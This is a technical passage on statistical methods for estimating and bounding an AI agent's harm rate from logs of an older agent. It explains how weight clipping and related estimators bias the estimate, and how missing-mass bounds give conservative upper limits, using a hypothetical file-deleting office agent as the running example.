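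The more heavily the score penalizes harm, the more clipping inflates the score of a policy whose harm comes from rare actions. An evaluator can avoid ambiguity about the direction of the error by estimating harm separately from benefit.

### When the bias is exactly zero

With ordinary harm labels, clipping avoids bias only if the target policy never does harm through an action whose weight exceeds M. Setting M at or above the largest possible weight meets this condition. For the office agent, the largest possible weight is 100, so clipping at 100 leaves every weight unchanged.

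The condition also holds if every clipped action is harmless. Suppose the new agent searched file names 200 times as often as the old one, and searching never caused harm. Clipping the weights on searches would not change the harm estimate, because each search contributes zero to it. Lichtenberg and colleagues note both exceptions for rewards and say that the bias is strictly downward in all other cases.

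A log in which no weight reaches the threshold doesn't meet the condition. About 37% of the office agent's 10,000-record logs contain no deletions. Clipping at 10 changes nothing in those logs, but the bias is still −0.0018. This is because the bias depends on all the actions the new agent could take, not only those in the log.

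## How variants of clipping change the direction

Clipping is one of several ways to control large weights, and they don't all err in the same direction. Suppose a method replaces each weight w with some other weight v. The algebra used for clipping then gives

bias = E_μ[(v − w)·h].

If v is never larger than w, the average harm estimate can't be too high. If v is sometimes larger than w, the direction of the bias depends on which actions cause the harm. Methods that divide by the sum of the weights or add an outcome model need their own formulas.

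### Methods that only shrink weights

Trimming sets every weight above M to zero, so it loses all the harm from the actions it affects:

bias = −E_π[h · 1{w > M}],

where 1{w > M} is 1 when the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With M at 10, the office agent's trimmed estimate averages 0.000194, against 0.000394 for clipping. Raising the threshold doesn't help until it reaches 100. At 99, clipping would recover 99% of the true harm rate, but trimming would still average 0.000194. The rule that Bottou and colleagues used, with the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the log, would trim every deletion in more than 99% of 10,000-record logs, because so few of these logs contain five deletions.

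Capping the product of weight and outcome, as Orenstein does, differs from clipping only when the harm label grades severity. If severities are zero or more, neither method gives an average that is too high, but the two can underestimate by different amounts. With a cap of 10, a deletion of severity 0.05 and weight 100 has a product of 5, which the product cap leaves unchanged. Capping the weight would reduce it to 0.5. When severities are large, capping the product lowers the average more. An edit that destroys 40 files and has a weight of 5 counts as 200 if the evaluator caps the weight, but 10 if the evaluator caps the product.

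Orenstein's method also raises products below −M to −M, so the bias can run in either direction if outcomes can be negative. The biases from the two caps cancel out if the products are distributed symmetrically around zero. Harm labels are never negative, and Orenstein acknowledges that capping around zero "forcibly biases" estimates of positive quantities.

Implicit exploration is the method that Gabbianelli and colleagues use, in which the weight is π/(μ + γ) for some small positive constant γ. The estimate keeps a share μ/(μ + γ) of each action's harm, so

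bias = −γ · E[Σₐ π(a|x)·q(x,a) / (μ(a|x) + γ)],

where q is the probability of harm and the average is over contexts. This is never positive. Setting γ to 0.0009 gives the office agent's deletions a weight of 10. The average estimate is then 0.000386, slightly below the clipped one because the method also shrinks the weights on edits.

The loss can be much larger at the γ that Gabbianelli and colleagues use in their guarantee for choosing among policies. For k policies, n records and confidence 1 − δ, they set γ = √(log(2k/δ)/n), which is about 0.021 for two policies, 10,000 records and 95% confidence. The office agent's estimate would then average 0.000134, or 6% of the true rate.

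Exponential smoothing replaces the weight π/μ with π/μ^α, where μ is the logging probability and α is between 0 and 1. Since a probability is at most 1, μ^α is at least μ, so the weight never grows. With α at 0.75, deletions again get a weight of 10, but the weight for edits drops from 5 to 1.6. This argument fails for continuous actions, because a probability density can exceed 1, which makes some weights grow.

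| Method | Weight used | Weight on a deletion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | w | 100 | 0.002194 |
| Clipping | min(w, 10) | 10 | 0.000394 |
| Trimming | w up to 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.000194 |
| Implicit exploration | π/(μ + 0.0009) | 10 | 0.000386 |
| Exponential smoothing | π/μ^0.75 | 10 | 0.000325 |

### Methods that also raise small weights

Double clipping, which Lichtenberg and colleagues use to offset the downward bias, caps weights at U and raises any weight below 1/L to 1/L, where U and L are both at least 1. They prove that the bias has two parts with opposite signs, which for harm labels are

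bias = −E_π[(1 − U/w)⁺·h] + E_π[(1/(L·w) − 1)⁺·h].

Capping the weights removes harm from the estimate, and flooring them adds harm to it. The bias is upward if the floor adds more than the cap removes.

The floor can add only a little to the estimate when the new agent is much more dangerous than the old one. The floor is never above 1, so it can add at most the logging policy's own harm rate, which is 0.000139 for the office agent. The actual gain is far smaller because the office agent's lowest weight is 0.95. Even a floor of 1 would add only 0.000005, compared with a shortfall of 0.0018.

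The floor matters more when the new agent is the safer one. Suppose the two office agents swap roles, so that the logged agent deletes on 1% of requests and the target agent deletes on 0.01%. Each deletion now has a weight of 0.01. A floor of 0.1 makes it count ten times as much as it should, and the estimate averages 0.000319 when the true rate is 0.000139.

Lichtenberg and colleagues say that double clipping pulls the estimate towards the logged average. A dangerous new agent therefore looks safer than it is, and a safe one can look more dangerous. In their simulation, which set U and L to the same value, double clipping had a lower mean squared error than ordinary clipping. The conditions favoured double clipping because actions with small weights still earned plenty of reward. Lichtenberg and colleagues give no rule for choosing U and L.

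Another group of methods pulls every weight smoothly towards 1. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, replace w with a power mean of w and 1:

v = ((1 − λ)·w^s + λ)^(1/s),

where λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the pull and s sets its shape. They want a correction that changes smoothly with the target policy, so that a learning algorithm can follow its gradient. They concentrate on values of s at or below −1, which put an upper limit on the weights. Setting s to −1 gives the harmonic version, v = w/(1 − λ + λw), which never exceeds 1/λ. Its bias is

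λ · E_π[(1 − w)/(1 − λ + λw) · h].

Harm from actions with weights above 1 pushes the harm estimate down, and harm from actions with weights below 1 pushes it up. Metelli and colleagues prove that the average corrected weight is never above 1 when s is less than 1. The harm estimate can still be too high, though, if the harm comes mainly from actions that the new policy takes less often. The correction stops raising small weights only in the limit as s goes to −∞, where it becomes min(w, 1), which is ordinary clipping at 1.

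| Method | New agent more dangerous | New agent safer (roles swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.002194 | 0.000139 |
| Clipping at 10 | 0.000394 | 0.000139 |
| Double clipping, cap 10 and floor 0.1 | 0.000394 | 0.000319 |
| Harmonic correction, λ = 0.1 | 0.000349 | 0.000142 |

The value of λ that Metelli and colleagues recommend depends on the number of records, the confidence level and the average squared weight. For the dangerous office agent, with 10,000 records and 95% confidence, it is about 0.017, which limits the weights to about 60. The estimate then averages 0.00094, less than half the true rate. Their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the error in a given direction is at most 0.084, which is 38 times the true rate.

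The geometric version, with s = 0, replaces w with w^(1−λ). It differs from the similar method of exponential smoothing by raising the whole ratio to a power instead of only the logging probability. This increases weights below 1, so it can overstate harm.

### Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights

A self-normalized clipped estimate divides the weighted harm by the sum of the clipped weights:

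Σ min(wᵢ, M)·hᵢ / Σ min(wᵢ, M).

Let m be the missing mass, E_μ[(w − M)⁺], and let b be the harm that clipping removes, E_μ[(w − M)⁺·h]. As the log grows, the numerator divided by n approaches R − b, where R is the true harm rate, and the denominator divided by n approaches 1 − m. The estimate therefore settles at

(R − b)/(1 − m).

This is below R exactly when b is greater than m·R, that is, when the harm rate within the removed mass, b/m, is greater than R. So the self-normalized estimate is too low when the behaviour that clipping removes is more harmful than the target policy's average behaviour, and too high when it is less harmful.

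For the office agent, b is 0.0018 and m is 0.009, so the removed mass has a harm rate of 0.2, compared with 0.0022 overall. The estimate converges to 0.000394/0.991 = 0.000398, which is hardly better than the 0.000394 from clipping alone. Trimming at 10 and then normalizing gives 0.000196, which is the new agent's harm rate on requests where it doesn't delete anything.

Normalizing treats the missing mass as equally harmful to the clipped data that remain, while ordinary clipping treats it as harmless. The difference is small here because the missing mass is under 1% and the remaining data show little harm. It could be large if the new agent spent much of its time on something the old agent rarely did. If clipping removed half of the target policy's probability and that half was harmless, the normalized estimate would converge to twice the true harm rate.

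When the weights are normalized, the direction of the bias doesn't depend on whether the evaluator codes harm as 1 or as 0, as it does with ordinary clipping. The normalized shares of harmful and harmless outcomes add up to 1 on any log, so if one is too low, the other is too high by the same amount.

The condition describes the value the estimate approaches as the log grows. In a short log, the estimate has some bias even without clipping, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Metelli and colleagues note that normalizing keeps the estimate within the range of the outcomes, so an estimated harm rate can't exceed 1. But they also prove that, without clipping, the worst-case error of the normalized estimate is about as sensitive to the confidence level as that of the plain weighted average.

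### Adding an outcome model

A doubly robust estimate uses the log to correct an outcome model's predictions. If the model predicts a harm probability q̂(x,a) for action a in context x, the estimate with clipped weights is

(1/n) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a|xᵢ)·q̂(xᵢ,a) + min(wᵢ, M)·(hᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ))].

Assume that the evaluator fitted the model on separate data and knows the logging probabilities. The first term then has an expected value of E_π[q̂], and the correction has an expected value of E_μ[min(w, M)·(q − q̂)]. The true harm rate is E_π[q]. Subtracting it leaves

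bias = E_π[q̂ − q] − E_μ[min(w, M)·(q̂ − q)].

The first expectation equals E_μ[w·(q̂ − q)], so the two combine into

bias = E_μ[(w − M)⁺·(q̂ − q)].

The bias is the model's prediction error on the removed mass. Errors on unclipped actions cancel, however large. The harm estimate is too high if the model overpredicts harm on average over the removed mass, and too low if it underpredicts.

When the office agent's importance weights are clipped at 10, the bias is 0.009 × (q̂ − 0.2), where q̂ is the predicted probability that a deletion causes harm.

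| Predicted harm of a deletion | Bias | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0018 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | −0.00135 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0 | 0.0022 |
| 0.4 | +0.0018 | 0.0040 |

*CAB* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2018) derives this bias for a clipped doubly robust estimate and for a simpler blend of model and data. The blend uses the clipped weighted average for the part of the target policy that the log covers, and adds the model's predictions only for the part that clipping removes. When the logging probabilities are known, both estimates have the same bias. Ordinary clipping is a blend whose model always predicts zero, so almost any reasonable model would improve on it. A trimmed blend relies more on the model because it replaces the whole of each trimmed action with the model's prediction. With a predicted harm of 0.05 for deletions, the office agent's estimate would average 0.0007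 instead of 0.0008.

If the logging probabilities are estimates, their errors affect the unclipped actions too. In the blend, these errors multiply the action's true harm rate. In the doubly robust estimate, they multiply the model's prediction error, so an accurate model reduces their effect.

Su and colleagues found that the blend was more accurate than ordinary clipping at every threshold they tried on classification and web-ranking data, where they knew the right answer. They also tested it on records from Amazon Music, where the logging policy gave, on average, only a third of the available actions any chance of being chosen. At most thresholds, the blend came closer to the result of a live test than plain reweighting or the model alone did.

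These results are less encouraging for rare harm because, in the classification and ranking tests, Su and colleagues trained the model on examples that showed the outcome of every action. A safety evaluator has to learn how harmful deletions are from a log that contains very few of them. Suppose the evaluator fits the model on a separate log of 10,000 records and uses each action's observed harm rate as its prediction. About 37% of such logs contain no deletions. Another 45% contain deletions but no harmful ones, so the model predicts zero harm and the bias is the same as with ordinary clipping. In the remaining 18%, the observed rate is nearly always above 0.2 and the estimate is too high. An evaluator who wants the bias to run in a particular direction has to build that into the model, for example by predicting that every clipped action is certain to cause harm.

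The "pessimistic shrinkage" in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, whose name refers to the outcome model and not to the direction of the bias, assumes only that no prediction is off by more than 1. The size of the bias is then at most the average amount taken off the weights. For each record, the method chooses the new weight v, between 0 and w, that minimizes

2λ(w − v) + v²,

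where the first term stands for bias and the second for variance. The minimum is at v = λ, or at v = w if w is smaller than λ. This is ordinary clipping with λ as the threshold.

The paper's optimistic version uses how well the model fits the data to get v = λw/(w² + λ). This weight peaks at √λ/2 when w is √λ, then falls towards zero as w grows. With λ set to 400, the peak is 10, and the office agent's deletions get a weight of 3.8, less than the 4.7 for edits. If the model predicted no harm, the estimate would average 0.00026, lower than the pessimistic version's 0.00039. For both versions, the bias is E_μ[(w − v)·(q̂ − q)], so its direction again depends on the model's errors.

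### Methods that minimize total error

Some methods choose the threshold that should minimize the mean squared error. This error is the squared bias plus the variance, so an estimate 0.001 too low counts the same as one 0.001 too high. When harm is rare, the threshold with the lowest error often produces a large downward bias.

For the office agent with 10,000 records, a threshold of about 17 gives the smallest mean squared error. At that threshold, the clipped estimate averages 0.0005, or 24% of the true rate. Always reporting a harm rate of zero would give half the root-mean-square error of the unclipped estimate.

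A real evaluator can't compute this optimum, because it depends on the unknown harm rates. Orenstein's method tries to get close to it using only the log. The evaluator lists some candidate thresholds in advance, starts at the highest and moves down. A lower threshold M is acceptable if, for every pair of candidates M′ and M″ at or above it,

|average at M′ − average at M″| ≤ c · t/(√n − t) · (σ′ + σ″)/2,

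where σ′ and σ″ are the standard deviations of the capped products, and c and t are constants. The method stops when the averages differ by more than this allowance.

Orenstein proves that, with high probability, the error is at most 4.25 times the best achievable sum of bias and scaled standard deviation among the candidates. The proof needs more than 100 million records to give a useful probability, though Orenstein considers that figure far too cautious. The guarantee limits only the size of the error, so the estimate could still be too high or too low.

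With Orenstein's experimental settings (c = 1 + √3 and t = 2) and candidate thresholds of 10, 50 and 100, the method would lower the threshold to 10 on a 10,000-record log from the office agent unless the log held at least 12 harmful deletions. The expected number is 0.2. A single harmful deletion shifts the averages, but it also raises the standard deviations enough to keep the difference between the averages within the allowance. The average estimate is therefore 0.0004, as with a fixed threshold of 10. With a million records and about 20 harmful deletions, the method would usually stop at 50, and the estimate would average 0.0012, about half the true rate.

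Orenstein's main experiment estimates the number of paths that cross a 10-by-10 grid from corner to corner without visiting any point twice, which is about 1.56 × 10^24. A simple sampler moves to a random unvisited neighbour at each step and often gets trapped, in which case the path counts as zero. The few paths that reach the far corner have very large weights. Orenstein compared this sampler with two that avoid some or all of the traps, over 1,000 runs of 10,000 paths each.

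| Sampler | Mean squared error, uncapped | Mean squared error, Orenstein's method | Mean absolute error, uncapped | Mean absolute error, Orenstein's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traps possible | 20.8 × 10^48 | 2.44 × 10^48 | 1.82 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^24 |
| Some traps possible | 1.52 × 10^48 | 0.96 × 10^48 | 0.78 × 10^24 | 0.97 × 10^24 |
| No traps | 0.031 × 10^48 | 0.024 × 10^48 | 0.14 × 10^24 | 0.13 × 10^24 |

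With the worst sampler, the method cut the mean squared error by a factor of more than eight. But answering zero on every run would have given almost exactly the same mean squared error, 2.43 × 10^48, which is the square of the true value, 1.56 × 10^24. The capped estimates must therefore have been close to zero. If the quantity were a harm rate, the evaluator would have reported almost no harm, despite the much lower error.

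The results also depended on the candidate thresholds, and Orenstein reports that another set that seemed sensible did worse. In a separate test on a mixture of two normal distributions, the uncapped estimate had a smaller error than Orenstein's method in one setting.

*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* takes a similar approach for a doubly robust estimate, choosing the threshold that minimizes an upper bound on the mean squared error. The method is called clipping in the paper, but it sets large weights to zero, which is trimming. The bound consists mainly of the squared probability of the trimmed actions and a variance term for the remaining actions. Neither term uses the outcomes, so the method would choose the same threshold whether the trimmed actions were harmless or disastrous.

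The paper covers policies that always take the same action in a given context, but the trade-off also applies to the office agent. Trimming deletions adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the limit, while keeping them adds 2/n, so the method would trim every deletion from logs of fewer than 20,000 records. The bias would then be 0.01 × (q̂ − 0.2), and the estimate would be too low whenever q̂, the model's predicted rate of harm from deletions, was below 0.2.

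## Turning clipped weights into an upper bound on harm

Clipping makes a harm estimate too low, but by no more than the probability that clipping removes, because at worst every removed action would have been harmful. Adding this probability to the clipped estimate gives an upper bound on the harm rate.

### The missing-mass bound

Clipping splits the target policy's harm rate into the harm C that the clipped weights keep and the harm b that they lose:

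R(π) = C + b, where C = E_μ[min(w, M)·h] and b = E_μ[(w − M)⁺·h].

Each harm label is 0 or 1, so b is at least zero and at most E_μ[(w − M)⁺], which is the missing mass m. Therefore

C ≤ R(π) ≤ C + m.

Unclipped weights average 1, so the missing mass is also 1 minus the average clipped weight.

Bottou and colleagues derived this kind of bound for trimming, with outcomes anywhere between zero and a known maximum. Their upper limit is the trimmed estimate plus the maximum outcome times the probability that the target policy takes a trimmed action. The clipping version adds a smaller worst-case term, because clipping keeps part of each large weight.

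With M at 10, the office agent's harm rate splits up as follows.

| Action | Target probability | Kept by clipping | Removed by clipping | Harm in the clipped estimate | Harm in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.000094 | 0.000094 |
| Edit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.000100 | 0.000100 |
| Delete | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.000200 | 0.009200 |
| Total | 1 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.000394 | 0.009394 |

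The bound of 0.0094 is about four times the true harm rate of 0.0022. The excess of 0.0072 is all harmless deletions, because the bound counts every deletion removed by clipping as harmful when only a fifth would be.

Trimming at the same threshold gives a bound of 0.000194 + 0.01, or 0.0102. This bound is looser because trimming also discards the evidence that most of the logged deletions did no harm. The estimator in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), which combines trimmed data with an outcome model, would give the same bound if the model predicted harm with probability 1. The estimator is designed for a small mean squared error, so it uses the best available model instead.

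### Counting safe outcomes

An evaluator can reach the same bound by estimating how often the new policy is safe. Clipping makes that estimate too low as well, so subtracting it from 1 gives a harm rate that is too high on average:

1 − (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M)·(1 − hᵢ) = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M)·hᵢ + [1 − (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M)].

The right-hand side is the clipped harm estimate plus the missing mass estimated from the log. The two procedures therefore agree on every log, not only on average. For the office agent, the clipped estimate of the safe rate averages 0.9906, and 1 − 0.9906 is 0.0094.

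The doubly robust estimate gives the same answer if its outcome model predicts that every action will certainly cause harm. Setting q̂ to 1 makes the model's prediction for the target policy 1 and each correction min(wᵢ, M)·(hᵢ − 1), which produces the left-hand side above. Coding costs from −1 for a safe outcome to 0 for a harmful one, as Sakhi and colleagues do, is another way to write this calculation.

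*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) uses the same switch with unclipped weights. For a reward between 0 and 1, the paper weights the reward to get a lower bound on a policy's value, and weights 1 minus the reward to get an upper bound. Without clipping, the switch doesn't affect the average, but it still helps with confidence bounds. Weighted outcomes can be very large but never negative, which makes a lower bound on their average easier to get than an upper bound.

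Predicting certain harm everywhere is more pessimistic than necessary, although it doesn't change the average. The evaluator can instead predict harm with a realistic model over the probability mass that clipping keeps, correct the model's errors with the clipped weights, and assume certain harm only for the missing mass. The expected result is still C + m however bad the model is, and a good model reduces the sampling error.

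### Computing the missing mass from the two policies

For single actions, the evaluator can calculate the missing mass directly from the action probabilities:

m = E[Σₐ (π(a|x) − M·μ(a|x))⁺],

where the average is over contexts. An action contributes only if the new policy takes it more than M times as often as the old one. With M at 10, deletions contribute 0.01 − 10 × 0.0001, or 0.009, and reads and edits contribute nothing.

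This calculation needs a sample of requests and the two policies' probabilities. It doesn't need harm labels, and nobody has to let the new agent act. If there are too many possible actions to list, the evaluator can have the new agent propose actions without carrying them out, and average (1 − M/w)⁺ over the proposals. The weight of a proposal that the old agent would never have made is infinite, so it counts as 1. (Long outputs make this harder, because a policy's probabilities multiply over many steps.)

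The direct calculation is also much more precise than 1 minus the average clipped weight in the log. In a log of 10,000 records, that average has a standard error of about 0.004, nearly half the missing mass. Most of the error comes from chance variation in the number of edits. A log of this size contains about 100 edits on average, each with a weight of 5, and about 22 extra edits would bring the estimated missing mass down to zero.

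If the evaluator estimates everything from the log, the bound falls below the true harm rate on about 4% of 10,000-record logs. If the evaluator uses the calculated missing mass instead, the bound is never below 0.009, so it exceeds the true rate of 0.0022 on every log, including the 82% with no harmful deletions. This holds for the office agent because its missing mass is larger than its harm rate. When the missing mass is smaller than the harm rate, the bound is conservative only in expectation until the evaluator adds an allowance for sampling error.

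### Actions the old policy never took

The ordinary weighted estimate misses all the harm from actions the old policy had no chance of taking. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls these "unsupported actions", and *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the resulting bias equals the expected outcome on them.

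The missing-mass bound still holds in this case, as Bottou and colleagues point out for their version. In the formula for m, an unsupported action has μ equal to zero, so all of its target probability counts as missing. If an old office agent never deleted anything, the estimate would still average only 0.000194, but the missing mass would be 0.01, so the bound would be 0.0102.

Self-normalizing removes this protection. Dividing by the sum of the weights forces the normalized weights to average 1, so missing deletions no longer pull the average below 1. The estimate would settle at 0.000196, with no sign that deletions were missing. Bottou and colleagues warn that this normalization gives wrong answers when the logging policy explores some situations poorly.

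For unsupported actions, no method can improve on the bound without an extra assumption. The true harm rate could be 0.0002 if the new agent's deletions never do harm, or 0.0102 if they always do. The old agent never deleted, so its logs would be the same in either case. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, call this partial identification, meaning that the data determine only a range for the answer, and the width of that range depends on the assumptions.

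If the old agent did delete occasionally, the evaluator could learn from a long enough log how harmful deletions are. The evaluator gives up some of that information by using a bound of 0.0094, because an estimate that used all of it would depend on a handful of records.

Comparing two new policies can be easier than estimating either one's harm rate. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to policies that choose software tools. Suppose the old agent never deleted, and two candidates each delete on 1% of requests, but one edits on 5% and the other on 2%. If they delete with the same probability on each request, the unknown harm from deletions cancels. The first candidate's harm rate is then 0.000057 higher, and a log of reads and edits is enough to estimate the difference. Where the harm from unsupported actions doesn't cancel,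 the paper's fallback is to keep the baseline policy's choice, which changes the policy being evaluated so that the log can support the comparison.

### Limiting how harmful the missing actions can be

The bound shrinks if the evaluator can justify a limit below 1 on how often the removed actions do harm. Call this limit B. The bound becomes

R(π) ≤ C + B·m.

If no more than half of the office agent's removed deletions could do harm, the bound would fall from 0.0094 to 0.0049. The limit B only has to hold on average over the missing mass, not for every action. That average is 0.2 for the office agent, so any B of at least 0.2 gives a valid bound.

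If the limit B is too low, the evaluator again reports too little harm. With B at 0.05, the supposed upper bound is 0.0008, about a third of the true rate. More data doesn't correct this, because the error depends on B and m, not on the length of the log.

B can come from the logged deletions. A log of 100,000 records would contain ten deletions on average, two of them harmful. The standard 95% upper limit on the harm rate of such deletions is 0.51, which gives a bound of 0.0050 before any allowance for sampling error in C. This assumes that the new agent's extra deletions are no more dangerous than the old agent's few, which could easily be false because the old agent may have deleted files only when it was obviously safe. If the removed deletions did harm 80% of the time, the true rate would be 0.0076.

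Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive limits from the assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes. They split a policy's value into the part the log covers and the part it doesn't. For the uncovered part, they assume that the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases. Suppose the old agent deleted only files that nobody had opened for at least a year, and deletions at the one-year mark did harm 20% of the time. If the probability of harm changes by at most 10 percentage points per month since the file was last opened, deleting a file last opened 11 months ago does harm at most 30% of the time. The limit is 60% at 8 months and 100% at 4 months or less, where the assumption no longer helps.

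With several covered cases nearby, the evaluator takes the lowest limit that any of them implies. Khan and colleagues prove that uncovered cases don't tighten one another's limits, so this rule solves the whole problem without a numerical search. In two tests that combined real and simulated data, their bounds were valid and tighter than bounds without the smoothness assumption. They recommend repeating the calculation for several values of L to show how much the conclusion depends on L. The smoothness assumption needs particular care for harm because similar cases can differ sharply in danger. For example, a file that another program needs may look almost identical to one that nothing uses.

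Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, give a more general version that shows exactly what a limit has to get right. The evaluator lists all the outcome models that might be true. For single actions, the upper bound is the largest value over those models of

E_π[q] + E_μ[v·(h − q)],

where q is a model's predicted harm and v is any set of weights. When q is the true harm probability, the second term is zero and the expression equals the true harm rate, whatever the weights. The largest value over the list therefore can't be lower, provided the true model is on the list. With clipped weights and a list of every possible model, the answer is C + m. Restricting the list to models in which deletions do harm with probability at most B gives C + B·m.

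If the list leaves out the truth, the bound may fail. Jiang and Huang note that the upper limit can then even drop below the lower one, which would at least alert the evaluator. An evaluator who uses a limit on the harm from deletions gets no such warning, because the lower limit for the office agent is 0.0004 for any B and the upper limit is never below that.

### Graded severity

Some harms are worse than others, and an evaluator may want to record a severity s instead of a yes-or-no label. If severity lies between 0 and a known maximum S, the same derivation gives

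E_μ[min(w, M)·s] ≤ E_π[s] ≤ E_μ[min(w, M)·s] + S·m.

The maximum loss has to come from a real limit, such as a cap on how many files the agent can touch in one request. The largest loss in the log isn't enough, because actions missing from the log may cause larger losses.

Suppose a harmful read or edit loses one file, a harmful deletion loses 1 or 19 files with equal probability, and no request can affect more than 50 files. The new agent then loses 0.020 files per request on average. Clipping at 10 gives an estimate of 0.002, and the upper bound is 0.002 + 50 × 0.009, or about 0.45. Because the bound assumes that every removed deletion loses 50 files, it is more than twenty times the true value, compared with about four times for the harm rate.

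For graded outcomes, Sakhi and colleagues show that capping the product of weight and cost makes one of their confidence bounds tighter than capping the weight alone. Here, that product is w·(S − s), where S − s is how far the outcome fell short of the worst case. Capping it can only lower the estimated margin of safety, so the bound on severity remains conservative on average.

Average severity can be low even when rare disasters are possible, so bounding the probability of reaching each level of severity is often more useful. For any level t, the evaluator labels an outcome 1 if its severity is at least t and 0 otherwise, then applies the ordinary bound. The missing mass is the same at every level.

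| Files lost in one request | True probability | Clipped estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0004 | 0.0094 |
| At least 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 |
| At least 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 |
| All 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 |

The bound hardly falls as the losses get larger. The clipped weights alone can't rule out that the new agent would lose 50 files on 0.9% of requests.

Two papers estimate the whole distribution of outcomes in this way, one level at a time, with unclipped weights. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) finds confidence limits at selected levels and joins them into a band, which works because the probability of staying at or below a level can't fall as the level rises. Any distribution inside the band is possible, so the worst one gives a bound on the average, a percentile or another summary. The paper assumes that the logging policy covers every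 action the target policy might take, but an evaluator can drop that assumption by using the missing-mass bound at each level.

Both papers estimate the probability that an outcome is at most t. When the outcome is severity, this is the probability of a mild outcome. Clipping the weights would make that estimate too low and the estimated probability of a severe outcome too high, which is the safe direction. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) has an estimator with "clip" in its name, but it caps the estimated probability at 1 rather than the weights, so it doesn't have this effect.

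That paper also shows how errors in the distribution affect other measures of risk, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average severity in the worst share α of cases. An error of m in the distribution can change CVaR by up to S·m/α. For the worst 1% of the office agent's requests, that is 50 × 0.009/0.01, or 45 files. The true CVaR is about 2 files and its upper bound is about 45, so with 0.9% of the mass missing, the evaluator knows very little about the worst 1% of requests.

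### More data or better coverage

Bottou and colleagues derive two intervals from the missing-mass bound. The outer interval measures sampling error in the clipped estimate and shrinks as records accumulate. The inner interval runs from the clipped value to that value plus the worst case for the missing mass, and it shrinks only with better coverage.

For the office agent with M = 10 and 10,000 records, the sampling error is about 0.001 either way at 95% confidence, and the inner interval is 0.009 wide. A million records would cut the sampling error to 0.0001 but leave the inner interval 0.009 wide. If the old agent had deleted on one request in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the weight on deletions would have been 10 and the missing mass would have been zero.

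Improving coverage of a dangerous action means taking it more often, which causes more harm. Those extra deletions would have raised the old agent's harm rate from about 14 to 32 per 100,000 requests. Randomization was much less harmful in the ad experiment on Bing. Bottou and colleagues multiplied the minimum scores for prominent ads by a random factor that averaged 1, with 95% of its values between 0.52 and 1.74. Users saw slightly more of these ads than a control group without randomization, but clicks and revenue did not change significantly.

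The experiment estimated how the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue would respond to higher or lower minimum scores. The inner intervals were narrow for changes within the range the random factor had covered and widened sharply outside it. The live test that confirmed the estimates was well inside that range. It therefore supports the clipped estimates where coverage was good, but doesn't show whether the worst-case allowance holds where coverage was poor.

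Bottou and colleagues also narrowed the inner intervals without collecting new data. Users see which ads appear on a page but not the scores behind them, and many different scores lead to the same page. Weighting each record by how likely the displayed set of ads was, instead of how likely the scores were, made the old and new policies overlap much more. The same data could then evaluate a noticeably wider range of changes.

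The same improvement may be possible with an agent's logs. Suppose the new office agent makes all its edits with a tool that the old agent didn't have. Weighting by tool would make every edit unsupported and raise the missing mass from 0.009 to 0.059. If the tool affects harm only through the change it makes to the file, the evaluator can weight by that change instead. Edits then have a weight of 5 again and add nothing to the missing mass.

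The substitution is valid only if the new weighting variable accounts for every way the policy's choice can affect the outcome. Weighting by the displayed ads was enough to estimate clicks but not revenue, because the scores also affected the price of each click. Bottou and colleagues therefore added the prices of the clicked ads to the weighting variable. Likewise, if the new editing tool sent a copy of each file to an outside server, weighting by the change to the file would miss that harm.

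## Adding sampling error and choosing the threshold

The missing-mass bound is at least the true harm rate on average, but chance can make the clipped estimate too low on any one log. To claim 95% confidence, the evaluator has to add an allowance for sampling error. Raising the threshold M increases this allowance and reduces the missing mass, so the best threshold balances the two.

### Why a lower limit is easier than an upper one

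Weighted outcomes are never negative, but they can be very large. To find a lower confidence limit on their average, an evaluator can replace every value above some threshold c with c. This cannot raise the average, so a lower limit on the capped average also holds for the original one. The capped values lie between 0 and c, so the evaluator can use a textbook formula for averages of values in a known range, without knowing how large the original values can get.

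Capping the weights doesn't give an upper bound, because the uncapped average may be far above the capped one. No other method gives one either without some information about the tail of the weights. Suppose the old policy takes a certain harmful action once in a million requests. About 99% of logs with 10,000 records don't contain it. If the action's weight is V, it adds V/1,000,000 to the new policy's harm rate. A method that is right on 95% of logs would have to report at least V/1,000,000 on at least 94% of logs that don't contain the action, counted as a share of all logs. If V could be arbitrarily large, the reported bound would have to be infinite.

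*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) traces the general result to a 1956 paper by Bahadur and Savage. If a test of a one-sided claim about an average is valid for every distribution with a finite average, its chance of rejecting a false claim never exceeds its permitted rate of false alarms. In the version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), outcomes have no limit in either direction, and any valid confidence interval has infinite expected length.

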